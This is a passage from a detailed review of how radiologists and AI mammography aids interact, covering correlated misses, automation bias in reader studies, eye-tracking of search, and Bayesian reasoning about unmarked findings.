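| Karolinska | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 91% |
| Radboud | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 93% |

A correlation of 0.4 between misses matches the highest of the three score correlations. Putting the Emory figure of 0.40 straight into the formula for misses would overstate the loss, giving a combined sensitivity of 91% instead of 94%. However, the Emory and Karolinska correlations are probably too low. Mastrianni and colleagues call them rough because the radiologists' assessments were so coarse, and coarse scales usually weaken a measured correlation. The implied correlations between misses could also be higher if very low scores tend to coincide more than the bell-curve model allows.

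Breast density alone accounts for little of the overlap between the cancers that radiologists and AI find hard to see. In the Karolinska data, both did worse as density rose. Mastrianni and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. From the least to the most dense breasts, the AI's area fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and the radiologists' from 0.92 to 0.78. But the correlation between radiologists and AI on cancers was between 0.60 and 0.67 within every density group, almost as high as in the whole set, so most of the overlap must come from other features of the individual cancers.

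### Overlap on cancers and overlap on healthy women

Mastrianni and colleagues also studied the rule that a case is positive if either the reader or the AI calls it positive. They proved that, with the AI's threshold fixed, the area under the combined curve decreases as the correlation on cancers rises and increases as the correlation on healthy cases rises.

The reason is a matter of counting:

positive for either = positive for the reader + positive for the AI − positive for both

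Correlation increases the number of cases that both the reader and the AI call positive, so it reduces the number that at least one calls positive. For cancers, this lowers combined sensitivity. If their misses are independent, both find 68 of the 100 cancers in the running example, and at least one finds 80 + 85 − 68 = 97. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4, both find about 74 and at least one finds about 91.

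Among healthy women, overlap between the reader's and the AI's errors reduces false alarms. With the earlier false-alarm rates of 4% for the reader and 8% for the AI, at least one of them would flag about 12% of healthy women if their errors were independent. If the AI also flags every woman the reader wrongly recalls, the figure drops to 8%.

The ideal partner for a reader would therefore miss different cancers but raise the same false alarms. The three datasets show the opposite pattern, with clearly higher correlations on cancers than on healthy cases. This pattern is better suited to an AI that clears women without a human reading, because a case then counts as negative if either the reader or the AI calls it negative, which reverses the theorem's two effects. In ordinary reading, the theorem's effect on false alarms matters less because the reader does not recall every woman with a mark.

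Mastrianni and colleagues checked their models by applying rules for combining the radiologist and the AI to the recorded scores. In the Radboud data, the models with the measured correlation closely followed the combined curve for "positive if either is positive", and a model that assumed independence did not. For the Emory and Karolinska data they tested only rules that let the AI clear women, and independence again fitted less well. The "either positive" rule matters most for a reading aid, but they tested it only in the Radboud data, using one radiologist and 150 mammograms. That test also treats the radiologist's scores as fixed, so it covers shared difficulty but not any effect the AI may have on how a radiologist reads.

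### Lesions that are hard to locate

In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme, all in women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had reported as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that about a quarter of the cancers were "missed", meaning they had been visible at the time and should have led to a recall. The other earlier mammograms showed either no sign of the cancer or signs too weak to act on.

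The team tested two publicly available AI models, GMIC and GLAM, after further training on Australian images. GMIC detected 83% of the missed cancers and 90% of the other cancers, and GLAM detected 80% and 87%. Size did not fully explain the gap, since GMIC detected 88% of cancers up to 2 cm, the smallest group. In an earlier analysis that Jiang and colleagues cite, overall texture barely distinguished mammograms with missed cancers from normal ones (an area under the curve of 0.53, close to guessing), which may also help explain the gap.

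Jiang and colleagues concluded that adding AI to two readers might catch over 82% of the cancers now overlooked, which seems too optimistic. GMIC also detected about 89% of the cancers that had been invisible on the earlier mammogram, which is hard to believe if it was reading that mammogram. It was probably reading the later images, on which the screening programme had found the cancers. If so, the 83% measures how well the model finds these cancers after they have had more time to grow, and it would probably have marked a much smaller share when the readers missed them. The seven-point gap still suggests that cancers missed by two readers remained somewhat harder for the AI to detect.

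A second part of the study tested whether the AI is less sensitive where radiologists disagree about a cancer's location. Two radiologists, who knew that every case contained cancer, drew boxes around the lesions in 856 cases. Where the boxes matched almost perfectly, GMIC's sensitivity was 95.5% and GLAM's was 93.2%. Where they matched poorly, the figures were 90.8% and 87.5%. Among the missed cancers with poorly matching boxes, GMIC found 79% and GLAM 74%. Sensitivity fell steadily but modestly as agreement decreased, and the AI remained useful even on the hardest group.

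Training may add to the overlap. Jiang and colleagues took the cancers for the extra training from the screening archive, and the 729 reviewed cases included no known interval cancers. A model trained mostly on cancers that readers found may become best at recognising the kinds that readers already recognise.

### Counts from readers who had the AI's output

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much stronger overlap. At Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, single radiologists read 24,427 screening mammograms with AI help. The AI marked 172 of the 187 cancers that the radiologists found (92%) but only 3 of the 18 interval cancers that followed (17%). It gave seven more of these 18 examinations a raised score, but for a mark elsewhere in the breast.

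The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so the 3 out of 18 does not measure how often an AI would mark cancers missed by an unaided reader. If a mark led a radiologist to a cancer she would otherwise have overlooked, that cancer counts among the 187 and not among the misses. The 18 remaining misses are mostly cancers the AI did not mark, which makes the AI look weaker on the readers' misses than it was. In the other three, the radiologist could see the mark and did not recall the woman.

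The 18 cancers are also an unusual group. MRI found nine of them in women under surveillance for high risk, and some of these may not have been visible on a mammogram. Eight were in women with previous breast surgery or a metal or gel marker left by a biopsy, although such women made up only 21% of those screened. With so few cancers, one or two more marks would change the percentage a lot.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* has a similar limitation. The AI was the first reader, and it had also missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the human second reader missed. Some of those 32 were probably hard for anyone to see. Others may be cancers that the second reader would have found without an AI but passed over because the AI had not marked them.

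## How readers search and judge areas the AI leaves unmarked

In the example with 20 hard cancers, a reader working alone finds six of the 15 cancers that the AI misses, and estimates of combined sensitivity count all six as found. But a reader working with the AI sees no mark on these cancers and may see marks elsewhere in the image.

Marks can lead the reader to miss some of these six cancers. They draw attention to particular places, which may leave less time for the rest of the breast. A reader who has dealt with every mark may also feel finished and stop searching sooner. And a reader who notices a faint unmarked shadow knows that the software analysed the same spot without flagging it, which is some reason to think the shadow harmless. These effects make the reader more likely to miss the cancers that the AI missed, so the reader's misses become linked to the AI's even where a cancer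 is no harder to see than usual.

Even without AI, radiologists who have found one abnormality on an image are more likely to miss others. *Satisfaction of search* (2026), an experiment with a stand-in for medical images, linked such misses to ending the search early. An AI mark might also end a search early, even if it points to nothing abnormal. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), a cue on the wrong item cut detection of a hidden letter from 63% without cues to 42%, but only when the cues were usually right.

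### Where radiologists look when they have marks

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read all 150 unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with the AI system Transpara. The system showed a risk category for the whole examination as soon as the radiologist opened it. Pressing a button showed marks on the suspicious regions, each with a score from 1 to 100.

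With the AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds on average instead of 4.4. The share of the breast area that their gaze covered, counting a small circle around each point where their eyes rested, fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, with a drop for 10 of the 12 radiologists. Less coverage doesn't necessarily mean a worse search, since experienced radiologists look directly at less of an image than beginners do and still find more.

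Radiologists looked at even less of the breast once the AI's marks were on the screen. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the full study, gives a gaze coverage of 7.5% before the radiologist pressed the button to show the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Part of that drop would occur in any second look, because the radiologist had already examined the breast once.

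With AI support, radiologists' mean reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for examinations the AI rated low risk and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for those it rated medium-high. The average over all examinations hardly changed. Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

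In this set of mammograms, the shift of effort improved the readers' performance, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance, and specificity changed little. The AI alone did even better, with an area of 0.99. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, thought the readers could have trusted this AI more than they did.

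The gain was uneven across the AI's categories:

| AI's category for the examination | Readings of cancers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 708 | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Medium-high risk | 144 | 54.9% | 61.8% |
| Intermediate risk | 48 | 46% | 40% |
| Low risk | 0 | – | – |

No cancer fell into the low-risk category, so radiologists could not miss one by hurrying through those examinations. The study therefore gives almost no evidence about cancers that an AI misses outright. The intermediate category provides the closest evidence, but its 48 readings are of only four cancers, and the drop amounts to three readings.

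One of those four cancers was an ill-defined mass in a 50-year-old woman. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when they read unaided, and four did with the AI. Five switched from recalling her to not recalling her, and one switched the other way. The AI's highest score anywhere on her images was between 40 and 59, and this middling score may have reassured the five much as a missing mark would.

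### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the AI is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when it errs. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial system from Lunit, which marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The team had chosen the cases to include many AI errors. In 14 of the cancers the AI had failed to highlight the right area, and in 14 healthy women it had marked something harmless. The other cases were 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly and six healthy women it had left unmarked.

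The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI (p = 0.002). Alberdi and colleagues reported a similar effect with older CAD software in 2004.

The readers coped better with false marks. Their median specificity on the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked was 21% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these normal mammograms, on which the AI had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The AI's threshold is so low that a mark is not always a warning, and a worried reader may take a score of 35 out of 100 to mean that the finding is probably nothing.

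On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On healthy women with false marks, fixations became shorter with the AI, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, according to the research team's abstract. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers instead. The abstract is right, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the *Radiology* paper as explaining the result by a "quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks. When the AI's output was correct, the readers' gaze did not change.

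### How far to trust the 32 points

Every reader in the study by Taib and colleagues read unaided first and with the AI second. Memory of the first round probably does not explain the 32-point fall, since a reader who remembered a suspicious spot would tend to recall the woman again. A general drift towards recalling fewer women is harder to rule out, because in the second round the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women with false marks, about 61% instead of 79%. If the AI did not cause that 18-point drop, a drift of the same size would account for more than half of the 32-point fall. But the AI's low scores may equally well have caused both drops.

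Cancer was also far more common in the study than in routine screening. Forty of the 60 women had it, compared with about six in every 1,000 in the German programme. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe points out that readers miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer. In routine screening, the same ten readers might have found fewer than 71% of these cancers unaided, so their sensitivity would have had less room to fall when they used the AI.

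The study could also understate the problem because its readers had little experience of working with AI. A radiologist who has used a good system for years may rely on it more because it has usually been right. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The fall in sensitivity is probably real, but 32 points is a poor estimate of its size in a clinic.

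A second Dutch experiment, also in Gommers's thesis, avoids the problem of order. Nine screening radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, in an order that the researchers randomised: without AI, with marks on request, and with marks visible from the start. In both AI conditions the risk category for the whole examination was visible at once. Half of the women had cancer, and the researchers had deliberately picked more cases than usual in which the AI's score was misleading. The reported percentages correspond to nine cancers that the AI left without any mark and 66 that it scored highly enough to put at least one mark on the images. Converted into counts, the results are:

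| Cancers | Readings | Recalled without AI | Recalled with marks on request | Recalled with marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI placed a mark | 594 | 473 | 498 | 480 |
| AI placed no mark | 81 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| All | 675 | 495 | 514 | 490 |

On the unmarked cancers, sensitivity fell from 27% unaided to 20% with marks on request and 12% with marks from the start. With nine cancers and a correction for multiple comparisons, neither fall is statistically significant, but both are in the same direction as the British result, and a fixed order cannot have produced them. When the marks were visible from the start, the radiologists gained seven correct recalls on the marked cancers and lost 12 on the unmarked ones, so they made five fewer correct recalls overall than without AI.

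The unmarked Dutch cancers were hard to find even without AI. Unaided radiologists recalled 27% of them, compared with 71% in the British set, so detection had less room to fall when AI was added. The losses are more similar as a share of the cancers that readers could find alone, at 45% in the British study and 27% or 55% in the Dutch one, depending on when the marks appeared.

Gommers also reports results for all 48 cases in which the AI's score was misleading: 39 healthy women with high scores and the nine cancers. For these cases, the area under the radiologists' ROC curve fell from 0.38 unaided to 0.23 and 0.21 with the AI, and both decreases were significant. An area below 0.5 means that readers found the healthy women more suspicious than the women with cancer. These images misled the radiologists even without the AI, and its output misled them further.

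Whether readers gain overall depends on how many cancers the AI leaves unmarked in a set and how much they rely on the software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, an earlier Swedish reader study with many cancers in its set, reports that AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. Readers who stop sooner and recall fewer women will usually be right about the healthy women, who make up nearly all of a screening population.

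### Boxes on chest radiographs

Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked at more of the lungs on chest radiographs when boxes marked suspected lesions than when there were no boxes.

Of the 180 images, 120 showed a single nodule or mass and 60 were healthy. The team placed the boxes itself instead of using a real AI, correctly marking 96 of the 120 lesions and putting boxes on 12 of the 60 healthy images. It told the radiologists to expect 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The radiologists read all the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. On the correctly boxed lesions, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the box, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and spent 4.9 seconds more on the image. The share of the lungs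 their gaze covered rose by about 10 percentage points.

Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Dutch mammography study to differences in the type of image and the task. Session order is another possible explanation. The Dutch and British readers used the AI in their second session, whereas the chest radiologists had the AI's boxes in their first. In all three studies, readers searched less in the second session on at least one measure, and familiarity with the images may have contributed each time. Familiarity cannot fully explain the Dutch results, though, because those radiologists spent longer on the medium-high-risk examinations in the second session.

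The chest study measured gaze only on lesions with a correct box, so it does not show how thoroughly the radiologists searched when the box was missing. It does report accuracy on 12 lesions without any box:

| Radiologist's experience | Found with AI display (no box on the lesion) | Found without AI display |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 5 years | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 1 year | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

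Two radiologists did slightly better, and one did much worse. The radiologist with five years' experience agreed with the boxes on 95% of the 180 images. With the boxes displayed, this reader had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, nearly the same as the boxes themselves. The reader found 16 more of the boxed lesions than without the boxes but lost most of the unboxed ones. Overall sensitivity had been 79.2% without the boxes, so comparing the two totals would not reveal this loss.

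Three readers and 12 lesions are too few to establish the average effect. The spread between readers still matters, because a combined-sensitivity estimate uses a single figure for reader behavior. If some readers keep searching as before and others follow the software almost completely, that figure may describe none of them.

### Never looked at, or looked at and dismissed

Telling readers to search the whole image helps if they never looked at an unmarked cancer, but not if they looked at it and judged it harmless.

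Researchers sort missed lesions by how long the radiologist's eyes rested on them. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (2021), Wolfe, Wu and colleagues tracked 17 radiologists searching 80 mammograms for masses and sorted their misses using a scheme from 1978. In a search error, the eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they rest on it only briefly, for less than half a second in that study. In a decision error, they rest on it for longer, but the radiologist still does not report it.

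Search errors are a minority of the misses in mammography. One estimate, cited in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search*, puts them at 24 to 36%. Gommers and colleagues, who set the limit for a brief look at one second, found fewer. Their percentages translate into roughly these numbers of missed readings:

| Gaze on the missed cancer | Without AI | With AI |
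|---|---|---|
| Never on the lesion | 21 | 10 |
| One second or less | 50 | 24 |
| More than one second | 94 | 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

The AI roughly halved the misses in which the radiologist had not looked at the cancer or had barely looked, but removed only about one in seven of those in which the radiologist had looked for more than a second. The shift between categories is not statistically significant. The AI had flagged most of these cancers, so the table mainly describes how correct marks affect readers. It still shows that radiologists often look directly at a cancer for more than a second and do not recall the woman.

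In the British gaze data, the median unaided reader missed 29% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed. As a rough estimate, if as many as a third of those misses were search errors, the reader never looked at about one cancer in ten. For poorer searching to explain the whole fall in sensitivity with the AI, that share would have to rise to about four in ten. Yet the fixation rate dropped by only 0.03 per second. Readers spent 25 to 34 seconds on each case with the AI, depending on the number of marks, so they made about one fixation fewer per case out of roughly 14.

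The change in fixation rate seems too small to leave three more cancers in every ten unseen. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by the breast radiologist Pesapane, treats the eye-tracking data as explaining the mechanism. Taib and colleagues also attribute the undetected lesions to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. The data are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because a fixation rate measures how often the eyes stop, not where. If marks elsewhere in the breast drew the readers' gaze, they could have made almost as many fixations as before and still skipped the cancer.

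Readers probably missed unmarked cancers more because the lack of a mark reassured them than because they didn't look at them. Checking whether readers had looked at each unmarked cancer they missed, in each session, would test this directly. Gommers and her colleagues recorded eye movements in the experiment with randomised order and plan to use them to study how the AI's accuracy changes the search. Showing the marks only after the reader's own search reduced misses in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, but this doesn't settle the question, because the delay could protect either the search or the judgement.

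### How much reassurance a missing mark should give

Going along with a missing mark is not always a mistake. An AI that marks most cancers provides real evidence of harmlessness when it leaves a spot unmarked, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Let P be the reader's suspicion, meaning the chance of cancer as the reader sees it before considering the AI. Then

chance of cancer with no mark = P × (1 − sensitivity) / [P × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − P) × specificity]

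where sensitivity and specificity are those of the AI.

Suppose a reader notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of cancer at 10%. The AI has a specificity of 0.90 and, according to its manufacturer, a sensitivity of 0.85. Among 1,000 such shadows, 100 are cancers and 900 are harmless. The AI leaves 15 of the cancers and 810 of the harmless shadows unmarked. An unmarked shadow is therefore a cancer in 15 of 825 cases, or 1.8%, so the reader reasonably dismisses it.

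But the sensitivity of 0.85 is an average over all cancers, including obvious ones that no reader would doubt. If the AI marks only half of the cancers that look like this faint shadow, it leaves 50 of the 100 unmarked, and the chance that an unmarked shadow is cancer is 50 out of 860, or 5.8%. The reader's suspicion should still fall, but by a little under half instead of by four fifths. A sensitivity of 0.50 is plausible for such cancers. In the example with 20 hard cancers, the AI marks nine, and in the British study of Google's system, the AI's sensitivity on cancers that the first reader had missed was half of its overall sensitivity.

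| Suspicion before | Suspicion with no mark, if AI sensitivity is 0.85 | Suspicion with no mark, if AI sensitivity is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 19.2% |

The effect on recalls depends on the reader's threshold. Suppose a reader recalls every woman whose chance of cancer seems to be above 5%. Using the advertised sensitivity, this reader would dismiss any unmarked finding with an initial suspicion of up to 24%, but using the lower figure, the reader should dismiss only those up to about 9%. Women whose unmarked findings fall between 9% and 24% are therefore sent home when, by the reader's own threshold, they should be recalled. Without the AI, the reader would have recalled all of them.

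The specificity of 0.90 is also an average. Mastrianni and colleagues found that reader and AI scores are somewhat correlated on healthy cases as well, so the AI probably marks harmless spots that look suspicious to a radiologist more often than it marks other healthy tissue. If its specificity on such spots were 0.70, a missing mark should lower the radiologist's suspicion only from 10% to 7.4%.

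Radiologists don't work this out at the screen, and how much they actually adjust their judgment is unknown. The example shows that a careful reader who looks at the right spot and reasons soundly from the correct published figures can still be led to dismiss a cancer. More vigilance would not help this reader, who needs to know the AI's sensitivity for lesions that look as doubtful as this one, which a single standalone figure does not provide.

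### Counting the same evidence twice

The reader in the example mistakenly treats the AI's result as independent of what they have already seen. The shadow's faintness is one reason the reader's suspicion was only 10% to begin with, and also one reason the AI did not mark it. A reader who lowers their suspicion because the shadow is faint, and then lowers it by the full amount an independent result would justify because there is no mark, counts the faintness twice.

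Behavioural researchers use the term correlation neglect for ignoring the overlap between sources of information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model it mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce a person's expected loss if used perfectly. The most an AI can add is the value of the human's and the AI's information together, minus the value of the human's alone. The actual gain is smaller by a "behavioral penalty", the loss from combining the two badly, and the AI makes decisions worse whenever this penalty is larger than the value it could add. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap can do worse with an informative AI than with none, which cannot happen to someone who combines the evidence correctly.

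Whether AI assistance helps depends on how much of the AI's information the human already has. When there is little overlap, people benefit from the AI even if they neglect the correlation between its information and their own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them perform worse and a strong enough one makes them perform better. With large overlap, AI assistance is never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues also show that if the AI draws on a fixed pool of information, the overlap stays about the same as the AI becomes more capable. For a reader and an AI that look at the same mammogram, this suggests that greater accuracy will not by itself make the AI's misses independent of the reader's.

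The model is a theory of how such errors could arise, and it assumes correlation neglect. Experiments on how people combine several sources support it, as does a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse under some conditions. The model also assumes that the reader's own information is the same with and without the AI. That fits a reader who has seen the shadow and must judge it, but a reader who searches less because of the marks has less information of their own to combine, and that loss would add to the penalty in the model.

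Radiologists do not accept everything an AI produces. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was the AI in about half of the readings and another radiologist in the rest. Second readers were about twice as likely to correct an error by the AI as one by a radiologist, and they corrected more errors when they knew which had read first. Most of the extra corrections were rejections of the AI's false marks.

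The second readers kept 303 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked, but found only 20 of the 52 that the first reader had missed. Those 52 include misses by human first readers as well as by the AI, and many were probably hard to see, so some of the gap would exist even if the second readers had seen no marks. Still, a reader can reject a false mark by looking at one spot and disagreeing, but has to find an unmarked cancer without a mark to point to it.

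## Correct AI marks that readers dismiss

A reader can also miss a cancer that the AI has marked correctly, by judging the marked spot harmless and not recalling the woman. A more thorough search would not help, because the reader has already seen the lesion. In the Dutch eye-tracking study, AI support prevented few misses of this kind.

The usual estimates leave this loss out because they assume that the reader acts on every correct mark. Let q again be the AI's sensitivity on the cancers the reader would miss alone, and let a be the share of those correct marks that the reader acts on. Then

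combined sensitivity = Sh + (1 − Sh) × q × a

The independent-detection estimate and the overlap estimate use different values of q, but both set a to 1.

### Ignored marks in the CAD years

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) measured how often radiologists ignore correct marks. Eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms with and without CAD. In 66 of the cases, radiologists had missed the cancer in ordinary practice. CAD increased the eight radiologists' sensitivity by 9.9% and their recalls by 12.1%, both in relative terms. On average, they ignored 71% of the correct marks.

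Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an earlier conference report on the study, gives sensitivities of 58% without CAD and 64% with it. At those rates, the average radiologist found about 38 of the 66 cancers alone and 42 with CAD. If the four extra cancers are the 29% of correct marks that the radiologist accepted, CAD marked about 14 of the cancers the radiologist missed alone, and the radiologist dismissed ten of them. Acting on all 14 would have raised sensitivity to about 79%, which is what an overlap estimate would have predicted. The 71% dismissal rate probably overstates how often readers dismiss correct marks on ordinary cancers, because the study's set contained only cancers that someone had already missed.

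*CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes a larger experiment by Elodia Cole and colleagues in South Carolina. Two groups of radiologists, 29 in all, each read 300 digital mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without CAD and then with it.

| CAD system | CAD alone | Radiologists without CAD | Radiologists with CAD | Independent-detection estimate |
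|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCAD | 75% | 49% | 51% | 87% |
| R2 | 73% | 51% | 53% | 87% |

The radiologists kept their original rating in about 98% of cases, and sensitivity rose by only two points. Shared misses cannot explain such a small gain. iCAD marked 75% of the cancers and the average radiologist found 49% alone, so of every 100 cancers, the software must have marked at least 26 that the radiologist missed. (This assumes that the software's hits were marks on the cancers themselves.) Four radiologists in each group did improve significantly, and they were not the less experienced ones.

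Losses in live screening look smaller. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports on 201 cancers from CADET II, a British trial of single reading with CAD. The reader recalled 160 and dismissed a correct mark on 16 of the other 41. If the reader had acted on those 16 marks, sensitivity on this set would have been 88% instead of 80%. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues found no obvious pattern linking recall decisions to lesion size, lesion subtlety or the number of marks.

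### Why false marks make dismissal more likely

Suppose a reader gives a faint spot a 2% chance of being cancer, and the AI marks half of all cancers that look like it. Among 1,000 such spots, 20 are cancers, and the AI marks ten of them. If it marks 10% of the harmless spots, it adds 98 false marks, so 10 of the 108 marked spots are cancers, or 9%. If it marks 40% of the harmless spots, 10 of the 402 marked spots are cancers, or 2.5%. A reader who recalls women above a 5% chance of cancer should act on the mark in the first case and dismiss it in the second, although the AI's sensitivity is the same in both.

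Early CAD was often closer to the second case. Yee gives the false-positive rates of the two systems in Cole's experiment as 0.79 and 0.77. If these are shares of the cases without cancer, the software marked harmless cases about as often as cancers, and the radiologists were right to pay little attention to it. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks. Warren and colleagues cite a British study of older CAD that found 1.59 false marks per woman. At six cancers per 1,000 women, that is nearly 1,600 false marks for every six cancers. Google's current system placed 0.12 false marks per woman without cancer, or about 120 for every six cancers.

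Newer systems still mark more harmless findings than radiologists do. In a study by Shahrvini and colleagues, radiologists and an AI each had false positives on 10% of examinations, but the AI made nearly three times as many separate false findings, many of them benign calcium deposits (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

Radiologists seem to weigh a system's false alarms when they judge its marks. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists the prevalence of cancer, a hypothetical system's hit and false-alarm rates, and its verdict on a mammogram they could not see. The radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account only when the verdict was positive. They also overestimated the chance of cancer, by 30 percentage points on average. Only three of the 28 specialised in mammography. If this overestimation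 carries over to the clinic, where readers do see the image, they probably dismiss correct marks more because the spot itself looks harmless than because they distrust software in general.

A mark can change a reader's judgement if it comes with fewer distractions. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, nine readers could click on a spot that worried them to see whether CAD had marked it and how suspicious the software rated it. All other marks stayed hidden, so the software could not help readers notice a lesion they had overlooked. At low false-alarm rates, the readers' average sensitivity for masses that screening had missed still rose from 25.1% to 34.8%. The four radiologists gained less, from 24.9% to 29.3%. Averaging each radiologist's score with the software's gave a sensitivity of 32.7%, which suggests that these radiologists gave the software slightly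 too little weight.

### Marks on mammograms taken years before diagnosis

Overlap estimates often rely on old mammograms of women who later turned out to have cancer. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) examined how radiologists interpret the AI marks on such images. They ran two AI models, one commercial and one developed in Norway, on about 129,000 Norwegian screening examinations. For 281 women with screen-detected cancer, the two previous examinations, from about two and four years earlier, were available. The researchers selected the women whom a model had scored in the top tenth at both earlier examinations, which gave 43 women for the commercial model and 47 for the Norwegian one.

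Two radiologists who knew where each cancer had later appeared then reviewed the earlier images. For the examinations with a mark on the site of the later cancer, they reported:

| Model and time before diagnosis | Marks on the later cancer | No sign at the site | Vague sign, recall unlikely | Subtle or obvious sign of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, four years | 26 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Norwegian, four years | 27 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
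| Commercial, two years | 35 | 9 | 22 | 4 |
| Norwegian, two years | 35 | 12 | 17 | 6 |

Between 83% and 89% of these correctly marked examinations showed either nothing at the site or a sign too vague to make recall likely. The share with no sign ranged from 26% to 56%. The radiologists worked with hindsight, which should have made faint signs easier to recognise, but they came from within the screening programme and may have been lenient towards the original readers.

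These results weaken claims that AI "could have found" such cancers years earlier. The AI marked the right place, but a reader would have had to recall the woman for a spot that two radiologists mostly found unremarkable, even knowing that cancer was later diagnosed there. Further tests would then have had to detect a cancer that may have been tiny or not yet present. Martiniussen and colleagues think the models may pick up subtle patterns that radiologists cannot see. If so, a programme would benefit only if it investigated women on the AI's evidence alone.

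The sample also favours the AI because it includes only women with high scores at two consecutive examinations. The study therefore cannot show what share of all cancers AI could help detect earlier. Women with a high score only at the later examination might have had more visible signs.

A similar adjustment applies to interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI made 16 correct marks, but only five were on cancers that radiologists judged obvious on the screening images without seeing the marks.

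### AI-only findings at arbitration

Warren and colleagues found that arbitration removed most of the gain in sensitivity from using Google's AI as the second reader. Converted into counts, their results for cancers that came to light after the screen are:

| Cancers | Two human readers, before arbitration | Two human readers, after | Reader and AI, before arbitration | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
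| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

With the AI as second reader, 23 more women with interval cancers reached arbitration with a recommendation for recall, but the arbitrators recalled only four more. They upheld recall for a quarter of the later cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged, compared with about 40% when both readers were human.

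The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. Ordinary screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 appeared between screens and 52 were found at the next round. Only some of these decisions dismissed a correct mark. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the women. The AI had marked it in 44 of them and had marked one of several cancers in another four. In the other 36 it had marked only the wrong place, so an arbitrator who found nothing at the marked spot was right about that spot.

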